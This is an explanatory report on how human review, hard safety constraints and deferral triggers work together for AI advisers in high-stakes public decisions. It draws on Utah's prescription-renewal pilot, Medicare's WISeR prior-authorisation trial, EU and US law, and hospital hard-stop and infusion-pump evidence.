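# Combining human review, hard safety constraints and deferral triggers in AI systems for high-stakes public decisions

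## What the three safeguards are and how they are measured

Human review, hard constraints and deferral triggers are three ways of stopping an AI system's mistakes before they affect people. Organisations use them when an AI system helps make decisions about particular people, such as whether a pharmacy may hand out another three months of a medicine, whether an insurer will pay for an operation, what a refugee should do about an expiring permit, or which households in a district receive cash. An AI adviser is a system that recommends, drafts or carries out such a decision. The decisions are public in the loose sense that a government, a public insurer or an aid agency makes them, or a private company makes them under terms set by a public body.

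These decisions are high-stakes partly because they concern health or subsistence, meaning food, shelter and the money to pay for them. They are also hard to reverse, since restoring a benefit months later does not feed someone during the months they went without it. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, warn that failing to spot a model's errors can lead to serious and possibly irreversible harm. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which permits supervised trials of AI in regulated professions, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer gets larger and harder to undo.

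The people affected can seldom go elsewhere. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and some have no providers at all, according to a company proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A household that depends on a single aid agency has even less choice. A shortage of physicians also means that fewer are available to review an AI system's decisions.

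### One renewal request, four devices

An imaginary patient has an expired prescription for lisinopril, a common tablet for high blood pressure. She needs a renewal rather than a refill. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) explains that a licensed prescriber generally has to authorise a renewal, and that pharmacists typically cannot. She turns to an online service that works like the one in Utah's prescription pilot.

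The service verifies the patient's identity and has her photograph the pill bottle, then reads the name, drug and dose off the label. It checks Surescripts, a US network for prescription records, for anything more recent. It then asks the questions a physician would ask: what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has noticed side effects, started other medicines or supplements, developed allergies, fallen ill or had the blood tests the drug calls for. The AI adviser uses her answers to produce one of two outputs, renew or do not renew.

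Public Citizen (2026), a US advocacy group critical of the pilot, says a renewal that looks routine can be inappropriate because of a changed condition, overdue laboratory work, new side effects or an interaction with a recently added medicine. Suppose the AI adviser wrongly recommends ninety more days of lisinopril tablets for this patient, who began taking a potassium supplement in the spring and has not had a blood test for two years. Lisinopril can itself raise potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a careful prescriber would order a blood test first.

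Under human review, a physician opens her case before anything goes to the pharmacy, reads the output against the record, and approves, changes or rejects it. The reviewer has to look at this patient's case and has to have the power to say no. A draft Utah law of November 2026 requires both, and according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), it also lists five practices that do not count as meaningful review:

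- spot checks that cover some outputs and skip the rest;
- a look at the output once the patient already has it;
- a bare confirmation that the software worked or that someone filled in every box;
- a default under which the clinician's silence counts as approval;
- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the case at hand.

The last of these is difficult to enforce because a regulator can require a signature far more easily than attention. Here the physician has to notice that a test is missing. Some facts cannot be learned from the file at all. The AI cannot take the patient's blood pressure, but a pharmacist can, according to a comment in Drug Topics (2026). A physician who works only from the file has the same limitation as the AI.

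A hard constraint, or fixed limit, is a rule that blocks an output or action and that neither the AI nor an ordinary user can override. Hospitals call it a hard stop. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a safety bulletin on hospital medicines, uses the term for blocks in the electronic record that keep staff from ordering, dispensing or giving an unsafe drug. The renewal service has a list of permitted drugs and a ban on controlled substances, which the law restricts because they can be abused. Lisinopril passes both. A designer could add a rule that blocks it for any patient whose record shows a pregnancy, because the drug can injure a fetus. That rule would work whenever the record was right, but it would not address the potassium. A hard constraint works only if somebody has foreseen the danger and written a rule for it, and if the relevant fact is in the data.

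A soft alert is a warning that the user can dismiss. For example, a physician might see "No potassium test in 24 months" on the screen and either act on it or dismiss it. Dismissals are common, and override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026).

A deferral trigger is a condition that sends a case from the AI to a person. It might be low confidence, a missing test result or a contradiction in the record. In the Utah protocol, a newer prescription with a different dose sends the request to a licensed provider. If the service had a trigger for overdue potassium tests, a physician would take over this patient's request, but her neighbour, who had a normal result last month, would get the same tablets without physician review.

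The missing test could trigger any of these automatic devices, and the designer chooses whether a block, a warning or a handover follows. *Evaluation of the effect of refined management of prospective prescription review rules* (2026) describes a prescribing system at a county-level hospital in China that combines several of these responses. At the highest alert level, the software blocks the prescription and the physician cannot appeal, which makes it a hard constraint. One level down, the physician must give a reason and a pharmacist looks again, so the block works rather like a deferral trigger. The next level shows a pop-up that does not stop the prescription, and the lowest only adds an entry to the pharmacists' log. All of these are automated checks, a term that covers any rule, statistical test or second model that inspects the AI adviser's output without a person.

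Review and deferral both rely on a person, but Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, distinguish them by who produces the answer. Under human oversight, the machine answers every case and the person accepts or rejects the answer. In learning to abstain, their term for deferral, a second program assigns each case either to the machine or to the person, who then decides alone. The two can overlap in practice. A physician who receives a deferred case may also see the AI's suggestion, and is then reviewing an answer instead of forming one. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite available evidence that it is wrong.

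### Who authorises each case

How much protection these safeguards must provide depends on what the AI may do without human approval. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. Each level applies to a particular task and action within its workflow, so a single product can be at one level for reminders and another for prescriptions. The table applies these levels to the lisinopril request, using illustrative examples.

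| Level | Name | What the AI does with the request | Does a person authorise each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the date of the last blood test | Yes, the clinician makes the whole decision |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends renewal | Yes, the clinician decides and writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an order that is ready to send | Yes, the clinician must approve this order before release |
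| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the order, within set limits | No |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's blood pressure over months and adapts the treatment | No |

At A2 and above, the AI prepares something that a computer can execute. At A2, its release requires explicit, informed authorisation for each case, but from A3 upwards this is no longer required. Utah's pilot was still at A2 by this definition in November 2026, because a licensed practitioner authorised every request, as Tanner reported.

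Other classifications put the important division in much the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) places the move from advice to delegated execution at Level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) likewise distinguishes drafting orders for a clinician's approval from placing them, and argues that oversight is most useful before an irreversible step. Policy documents more often use the phrases "human in the loop", for a person who takes an active part in decisions, and "human on the loop", for a supervisor who watches the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose choosing between them according to the level of risk. The phrases correspond roughly to A2 and A3, but people use them too loosely for either phrase to show whether anyone approved a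 given case.

Liu and Liu expect A1 or A2 to remain the right level for some tasks, and do not treat A4 as a goal for every system. They leave it to independent evaluators to test whether different assessors would give the same system the same grade.

### What to count

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a safeguard stops or corrects. If an AI adviser makes 50 mistakes and the reviewers correct 20, their catch rate is 40%. A false alarm is a sound output that a safeguard needlessly blocks or passes on. It delays the patient's care and makes work for staff. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* also describes a slower effect, in which clinicians who see many false alerts come to override them out of habit and then miss the true ones.

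The deferral rate is the share of all cases, sound and wrong together, that the triggers pass to people. Review load is the human time that a safeguard demands, which comes to the number of cases reviewed multiplied by the minutes each one takes. A residual error is a wrong output that passes every safeguard and reaches the person affected. For a single safeguard the sum is short:

residual errors = the AI's errors × (1 − catch rate)

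The share of errors that two or more safeguards catch together cannot be calculated from their individual catch rates alone, because they may catch and miss the same errors. A deferral trigger only flags errors for a person to correct, so its contribution is the share of errors it flags multiplied by the share of those that the person corrects.

Published figures seldom fit these definitions exactly. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results for three strengths of alert at a specialty hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped the prescription in 3,321 of 3,427 cases, or 96.9%. Warnings stopped it in 54.2% of 68,341 cases, and reminders in about 1% of 52,146. Warnings accounted for nine in ten of the prescriptions stopped because there were so many of them.

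These percentages are shares of alerts, not catch rates. A catch rate would be the share of all wrong prescriptions that were stopped, including those that set off no alert. Some of the stopped prescriptions may also have been sound. The hospital gave different kinds of problem different alert levels, so the kind of problem varies along with the strength of the alert.

Companies in Utah's trials report to regulators how often physicians agree with the AI, how often hard stops fire and how often cases go to a person, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. These numbers need careful interpretation, because a high agreement rate could mean either that the AI is usually right or that physicians approve whatever they see.

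### An invented example

The following service does not exist, and its figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

- An AI adviser handles 10,000 cases a week and gets 300 of them wrong.
- Fixed limits stop 30% of the errors and 1% of the sound cases. A person decides every blocked case afresh, and correctly.
- A deferral trigger flags 20% of all cases, and the flagged cases include 60% of the errors.
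- A review takes 3 minutes and corrects half of the errors that the reviewer sees.

The assumption about blocked cases is optimistic, because people who decide them afresh make mistakes too. The figures also don't show whether the fixed limits and the trigger catch the same errors, which affects how many errors remain.

### Four views

Some people want a qualified person to decide every case. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) came close to this position in April, when it recommended suspending the state's pilot, arguing that renewals require clinical reassessment. Others would put fixed limits first, because a rule against the worst outcomes does not weaken when the reviewer is tired or the AI's explanation is persuasive. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes letting AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria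 and support clinicians on the rest. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) supports using all three safeguards together, and calls for explicit thresholds between what an AI may do automatically, what a clinician must confirm and what the AI must escalate.

Much of the disagreement is over questions of fact, including how many wrong outputs reviewers catch, how many of those an automated check would have caught anyway, and how much the review time and computing cost. Other factual questions are whether the safeguards fail on the same cases and whether a finding from a clinic would hold for a list of families waiting for food.

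## The view that a qualified person should decide every case

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, made up of eight physicians and three physician assistants, has put this view most directly. The board learned of the state's prescription pilot only after the service had gone live. In an April 2026 letter calling for the pilot's suspension, its members described every renewal as an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. They warned that patients who go without that assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

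The American College of Physicians (2026), a professional body with 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June with a fuller argument, part of which concerns facts that may be missing from the record. Whether a drug still suits a patient can depend on her recent symptoms, how regularly she takes it and what she now wants from treatment. An eighty-year-old who has fallen twice since the spring may care more about avoiding dizziness than about reaching a blood-pressure target, and she may mention this only because her physician asks about a bruise. The Utah service also asks questions, but neither it nor a physician who approves renewals from a screen would see the bruise. This argument therefore supports an appointment more strongly than it supports a physician's approval of each renewal.

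Another argument for this view is that physicians can be held responsible for their decisions. A patient can ask her physician to explain a decision, and a licensing board can discipline a physician who has no good answer. The college wants clear lines of responsibility in place before anyone reduces physician review.

A person can also make an exception. Suppose an insurer pays for a spinal injection only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and a patient cannot do the exercises because of a broken hip. Refusing the request would be absurd, and someone with authority can set the rule aside. Diane Hoffmann, a law professor writing in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, wants agencies to ask how far a decision depends on values before they automate any of it. Hoffmann also points to the 2023 review of who could stay on Medicaid, the US public insurance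 for people on low incomes. Programming errors, faulty data and weak oversight led states to improperly remove hundreds of thousands of people. A mistake in a shared program can harm everyone it processes, rather than only the people on one careless caseworker's list.

In their letters, the board and the college differ in how far evidence could change their positions. The board treated reassessment as by definition part of a renewal. The college opposed autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It refused to count a high rate of agreement between the AI and physicians as such evidence. It also warned that clinicians place undue trust in automated recommendations. That warning counts against the college's own remedy, since a physician who trusts the AI too much will approve its mistakes.

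Patients seem to want a weaker form of oversight than the board does. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reported a Gallup poll in which more than half of US adults would accept AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician can review and override them. That condition doesn't require a clinician to look at every decision.

### What the law asks for

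European law also mostly stops short of the board's position. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under point 5(a) of Annex III, these include systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each benefit decision, so having a supervisor who watches a stream of automatic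 decisions and can step in might satisfy both.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but left the human oversight duties unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only gained time.

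Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Germany uses the exception for national law narrowly. Its Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automatic decision only where a statute permits it and the official would have had no discretion, which protects officials' power to make exceptions.

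An organisation could evade a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a clerk who approves everything. To prevent this, guidance from European data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, holding that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally made the choice.

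American states have concentrated on health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question may make that decision. Washington followed in March 2026 with SB 5395. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care and reserves refusals for licensed or qualified health professionals. The firm also describes a state law, effective from January 2027, that requires the professional's judgment to be independent of the AI's recommendation. The *State AI Health Tracker* notes that New York's insurance law has a similar effect without mentioning AI, because it already requires a clinical peer reviewer to make any refusal. Tanner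 cites a count of 33 new state laws on AI in healthcare enacted by the end of July 2026.

### Approving without a person, refusing only with one

The insurance laws contain a weaker version of the view, in which AI may approve a request but only a clinician may refuse it. One reason for the difference is that an insurer that refuses a request overrules a treating physician who has already examined the patient and ordered the treatment, whereas an insurer that approves it agrees with that physician. A wrong refusal also keeps someone from care, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. The same rule for aid would let software add a household to a list but leave removal to a person.

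Automating only the harmless answer works badly for prescriptions, because either answer can hurt the patient. If the renewal service wrongly approves lisinopril for the patient who takes a potassium supplement, the approval endangers her, and no physician has examined her that day. A wrong refusal can also hurt her by leaving her without tablets. The American College of Physicians has made the same point about inappropriate continuation and interruption of treatment.

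Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities, has been testing the asymmetric rule since January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced the six-year trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). In six states, clinics that provide any of 13 services, such as spinal steroid injections for pain, must either ask for approval in advance or accept a review before Medicare pays. A private contractor in each state handles the requests with AI and clinicians. The table lists the possible results of an advance request under the May 2026 version of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide*.

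| Result | What it means for the patient | Must a clinician review the case first? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Medicare will generally pay; the approval lasts 120 days | CMS sets no such condition |
| Refusal | Medicare will deny the claim unless a new request or an appeal succeeds | Yes, to confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria |
| Partial approval | Medicare covers some of the requested items | Yes, for the refused items |
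| Dismissal | The clinic must correct an error and start again, or the request did not belong in WISeR | No, and nobody assesses medical need |
| No answer yet | The patient waits, or the clinic treats her and risks not being paid | There is no decision to review |

CMS expects an answer within three days, or two when delay could endanger the patient. A clinic whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as it likes and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise.

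The clinician who must confirm a refusal does so on behalf of a contractor with a financial interest in refusals. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor can earn a share of the savings from a refusal, unless the refusal is later overturned, and can lose part of that payment for inaccurate or slow decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low scores for quality cut payments by only 5–10%.

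Refusals have been numerous despite the review requirement. According to the records that EFF obtained, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it considers them prone to fraud or waste, so a high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong. In Texas, contractors approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) took these figures from EFF's lawsuit, which cited a *Washington Post* analysis. If both percentages describe the same requests, people reversed about 58% of the initial non-approvals (22 of every 38). Reviewers may have caught many of the AI's mistakes, or clinics may have supplied missing paperwork in the meantime.

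Complaints about waiting are better documented. In an April 2026 survey cited in the *Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, 16 Washington hospitals said that procedures once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight. The report also describes Michael Edgerly, 78, who was refused an injection for severe back pain on 4 March and approved for it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. Cantwell opposes the programme and had reason to choose a striking case, but CMS also found serious delays. In letters to contractors, described in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS cited 459 New Jersey cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, and questioned Virtix's pattern of denials and its blank or incomplete letters. CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix over missed deadlines, according to Parker Poe's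 *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny* (2026). The New Jersey contractor told CMS that it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog, and Arizona's blamed technical problems and a rushed start. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish whether any patient lost necessary care.

Some of the burden has little to do with AI judgment. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned of the new approval requirement only on arrival. The asymmetric rule about who may refuse would not have spared him the trip. The rule also permits automatic approval of every request, which makes the programme pointless as a check on unsafe or unnecessary treatment. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS a month before launch that its software was unfinished and that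 "auto-affirming is the only path available", so it planned to approve every request until the software worked.

Nobody has published how many wrong refusals the AI proposed or how many of those the clinicians stopped, which are the figures needed to test the safeguard. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

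### Utah's attempt to define real review

Utah's draft Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance law is meant to prevent the nominal review that the SCHUFA case exposed in Europe. The state's AI policy office posted the draft on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session, and it has no bill number yet. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient. This rules out spot checks and treating silence as approval. The draft also excludes review by a clinician who has too little time.

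The definition matters because the draft sorts AI systems by it:

- An *assistive* system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an affirmative decision.
- A *directive* system follows an approved protocol and acts first, leaving any review by a provider until afterwards.
- An *integrated autonomous* system can make a diagnosis, choose a treatment or issue a prescription, and no provider meaningfully reviews its output.

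Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* defines this as a contract that lets a company use AI despite a law that might otherwise prevent it, with terms that can include reduced fines, reporting duties and safeguards. Under the draft, no such agreement could waive malpractice liability, and whoever controls a system that acts before review would be liable for malpractice as a healthcare provider is. A company that had one exhausted physician approve thousands of prescriptions would therefore risk having its product classed as autonomous and being held liable for malpractice.

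The draft is more lenient toward individual clinicians. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have taken proper care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient's lawyer could rebut that presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake.

The way juries treat reviewers complicates the claim that responsibility makes people careful. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. Without AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. That rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who knows this has a legal motive to agree with the AI. In a second study, about three in four people sided against a radiologist who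 looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect the patient and also help the reviewer in court.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they wrongly assume people can reliably provide the oversight required. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they accept bad advice and sometimes override good advice. Green also argued that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. He wanted agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that their reviewers can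 perform the task, and submit both for public review before deployment.

WISeR gives some support to the second half of this objection. CMS lists clinician review first among the programme's safeguards but has not published how often that review catches errors. However, CMS also set up audits and quality scores, so it was not relying on the clinician alone.

Defenders of human review can answer that Green's evidence shows only that badly specified rules fail. A legislature can require a minimum time per case, access to the full record, power to reject the AI's output and pay that does not depend on the decision. It can also require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. Utah's draft covers time, information and authority in general terms, and would be easier to enforce if it set a minimum time per case. An inspector can see in a log that a reviewer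 closed sixty cases an hour, but without a set minimum, people can dispute whether that was "too little time". Under WISeR, contractors have an incentive to decide quickly, because CMS can cut their pay for slow answers.

This reply works when reviewers fail because of haste, missing information or fear of their employer, but not if attentive, well-informed reviewers still accept wrong outputs. Experiments on reviewers can test whether they do. A regulator could adopt this reply and also require evidence before deployment, as Green demands.

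### What would stand if reviewers caught nothing

Much of the case for human review is empirical. It includes the claims that physicians notice facts missing from the record, that they make sound exceptions, that fear of losing their licence makes them careful, and that wrong refusals do more harm than the delay caused by review. If reviewers corrected no errors, the safety argument would fail, and review would only delay patients' treatment.

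Two other reasons for having a person decide would hold even if reviewers caught few errors. One is that a person who loses a benefit or a treatment is owed an explanation from someone who can be held accountable for the decision. The other is that a public body should not exercise power over someone without an official who hears their side and could decide differently. But both reasons require the official to have real power. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failures. A reviewer who must approve 500 cases a day is in that position, and a patient can complain about that reviewer by name even though no one considered her case.

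These reasons also justify less than the licensing board asked for. A named official who explains decisions and hears appeals could satisfy them without reviewing every renewal beforehand, and the GDPR's right to human intervention works roughly this way. But this helps only people who appeal. Hoffmann describes a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's alleged use of AI to deny care after hospital stays, in which patients claim that nine in ten appealed denials were eventually reversed. Even if that is right, that figure doesn't measure the error rate among denials that nobody appealed. A patient too ill or confused to appeal would depend on someone checking the denial before it was sent.

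## The view that fixed limits should come first

A fixed limit can also protect a patient who is too ill to appeal, because it stops a wrong decision before it reaches her. For example, an insurer could buy software that has no command for refusing care, so that a person would have to make every refusal. People who favour fixed limits want designers to settle as much as possible this way and leave only the rest to reviewers.

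A dose ceiling only compares two numbers, so fatigue and persuasive explanations don't change its result, and every patient gets the same test. A regulator can also test a rule before the service opens, whereas it is hard to test in advance how attentive a physician will be on a Friday afternoon.

In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, the management professor Michael Santoro (2026) argues that late human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and that it depends on the same biases and gaps in information that the system was supposed to fix. For example, when dispatch software sends police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, dispatchers who second-guess each recommendation don't change the training data or the measure of risk. In another example, officers looking for a suspicious white van rely on how, where and when it is driven. Santoro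 argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide officers, designers can build them into the model.

Santoro still wants managers to monitor results and people to decide beforehand which constraints are non-negotiable. Santoro's examples are hypothetical and include no measurements. They also concern design in general, including training data and objectives, not just fixed limits. But a limit is easier to inspect than training data, and it can stay in place when the model changes. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that companies keep changing these systems after release, so a regulator may inspect one version while patients use another the following week. They also found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them.

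### How a fixed limit works

Software that uses a list of permitted drugs stops if the requested drug is not on it. With a list of forbidden drugs, a newly approved opioid would pass until somebody added it. Designers can restrict actions in the same way, as with the insurer's software that has no command for refusing care.

Some limits apply before the AI runs. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a diagnostic aid for clinics in Uganda that works offline on a laptop. It is meant to advise on diagnosis and leave prescribing to clinicians, but a small language model will usually answer if asked for a newborn's dose of an antibiotic. A separate program therefore reads the clinician's text first and refuses five kinds of request, including those for children's doses and controlled drugs. It refuses only if the text contains signs of both a request and a hazard, so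 that a clinician can mention a dose the patient has already received without being refused. The team calls a refusal written in code "deterministic, testable, auditable, and invariant under retraining".

Other limits apply to what the AI proposes. A dose ceiling caps the proposed dose, and an interaction check looks for forbidden pairs among the patient's medicines. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a system for traditional Chinese medicine that checks every prescription against 22 forbidden pairs of herbs, dose ceilings for 15 toxic herbs and a list of 14 herbs barred in pregnancy. If a prescription breaks a rule, the software rejects it and the AI writes a new one. The designers chose this over having the software edit the prescription without notice.

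Free text is harder to check, since a dangerous recommendation can take many forms of words. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, make the language model attach a form with seven required fields to each answer. The fields include the type of action, the model's confidence, any missing information and the patient whose record it consulted. A program then runs these checks:

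1. It confirms that the form is complete and readable.
2. It compares the form with the text, so that an answer labelled as general education cannot contain a specific dose. Diagnoses and treatment recommendations cannot go straight to patients.
3. It stops treatment advice if the form lists required information as missing.
4. It compares the patient's identifier with the one used to look up the record. A mismatch blocks the answer at once.
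5. Where two versions of a test case exist, it checks that the answers are consistent. Removing information from a case, for example, should not make the answer more specific.

After most other failures, the model gets up to two attempts to repair its answer before the case goes to a clinician.

The third check has a weakness because the model fills in the form itself. If it overlooks the missing potassium test in the lisinopril case, it will list nothing as missing and the answer will pass. A stricter rule would block any answer without a dated potassium result from the laboratory's record.

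### Limiting average harm or blocking an action

An AI adviser that learns from data follows a policy, meaning a way of choosing an action *a* from what it knows about a patient, *s*. *Constrained optimisation* looks for the most beneficial policy whose average harm stays below a bound:

maximise E[B(s, a)] subject to E[H(s, a)] ≤ d

Here B is benefit, H is harm, E means the average over all patients, and *d* is the highest average harm the designers will accept. If the system takes several steps with each patient, the designers add up the harm across the steps.

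*Action blocking* removes the forbidden actions before the AI chooses:

choose the *a* in A(s) with the greatest B(s, a)

A(s) is the set of actions that no rule forbids for a patient like this one. The software checks the rules again at every step, and if no action remains, it passes the case to a person or shows a standard message. *CORE-Acu* (2026) applies this idea to acupuncture. The software compares the proposed treatment points with one another and with the patient's conditions, then lists every forbidden combination. The AI has a fixed number of attempts to produce a plan with none. If every attempt fails, the software withholds the plan and shows a default warning.

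In a hypothetical example, 10,000 patients ask to renew lisinopril. Of these, 100 take a potassium supplement and have had no recent blood test, and renewal would injure 5 of them. Each immediate renewal counts as one unit of benefit, and a referral to a physician counts as zero because it delays the tablets.

| Method | Immediate renewals | Expected injuries | Patients who wait |
|---|---|---|---|
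| Average harm of at most 10 injuries per 10,000 requests | 10,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Average harm of at most 2 injuries per 10,000 requests | 9,940 | 2 | 60 |
| Block renewal if the patient takes a supplement and has no recent test | 9,900 | 0 | 100 |

Under the looser bound, the best policy renews for everyone, including the 100 patients at risk, because 5 injuries are fewer than 10. The tighter bound still lets the AI renew for 40 of them, with no medical reason for picking those 40. Action blocking treats all 100 alike and prevents all 5 injuries, but it delays tablets for 95 people who would not have been harmed.

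Both methods can fail on bad information. The bound on average harm depends on an estimate that 5% of these patients would be injured, and a service with older or sicker patients might exceed the bound without anyone noticing. Action blocking needs no such estimate, but it depends on correct information about each patient. If a patient never mentioned her supplement, the rule would not apply to her and she would get the tablets.

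### The hard stop that delayed treatment

The clearest test of a block in ordinary hospital use is a randomised trial published in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two Pennsylvania hospitals either to a new block in the ordering software or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

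The block was slightly weaker than a hard constraint as defined here. A clinician could bypass it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, called it a "nearly hard stop".

The alert changed what clinicians did. After 57% of the 194 alerts, they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the comparison group when the alert would have appeared. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end.

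The hospital's ethics board at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the comparison group such an obviously useful alert. About six months into the trial, it stopped the study because the block had delayed or prevented needed treatment for four of the 52 patients involved in the alerts. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin.

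A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody had checked records to see how many patients who received both drugs were injured. The hospitals continued with the pharmacists' calls. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

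### Dose limits on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, provide a much larger record. A nurse enters the dose, and the pump's software compares it with the hospital's limits for that drug. The nurse can override a soft limit, but at a hard limit she has to enter a new dose, cancel the infusion or run the pump without the safety software.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Nurses overrode 93% of soft-limit alerts. Hard limits produced far fewer alerts, about 2.5 for every 100 infusions that used the software, yet they accounted for 68% of the cases the researchers counted as "good catches".

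This comparison is biased towards hard limits. The researchers, who work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, but counted a soft-limit alert only if the nurse changed something. The hard-limit total would therefore include any cases where a nurse responded by switching off the safety software. The data also do not show how many of the original doses would have harmed anyone.

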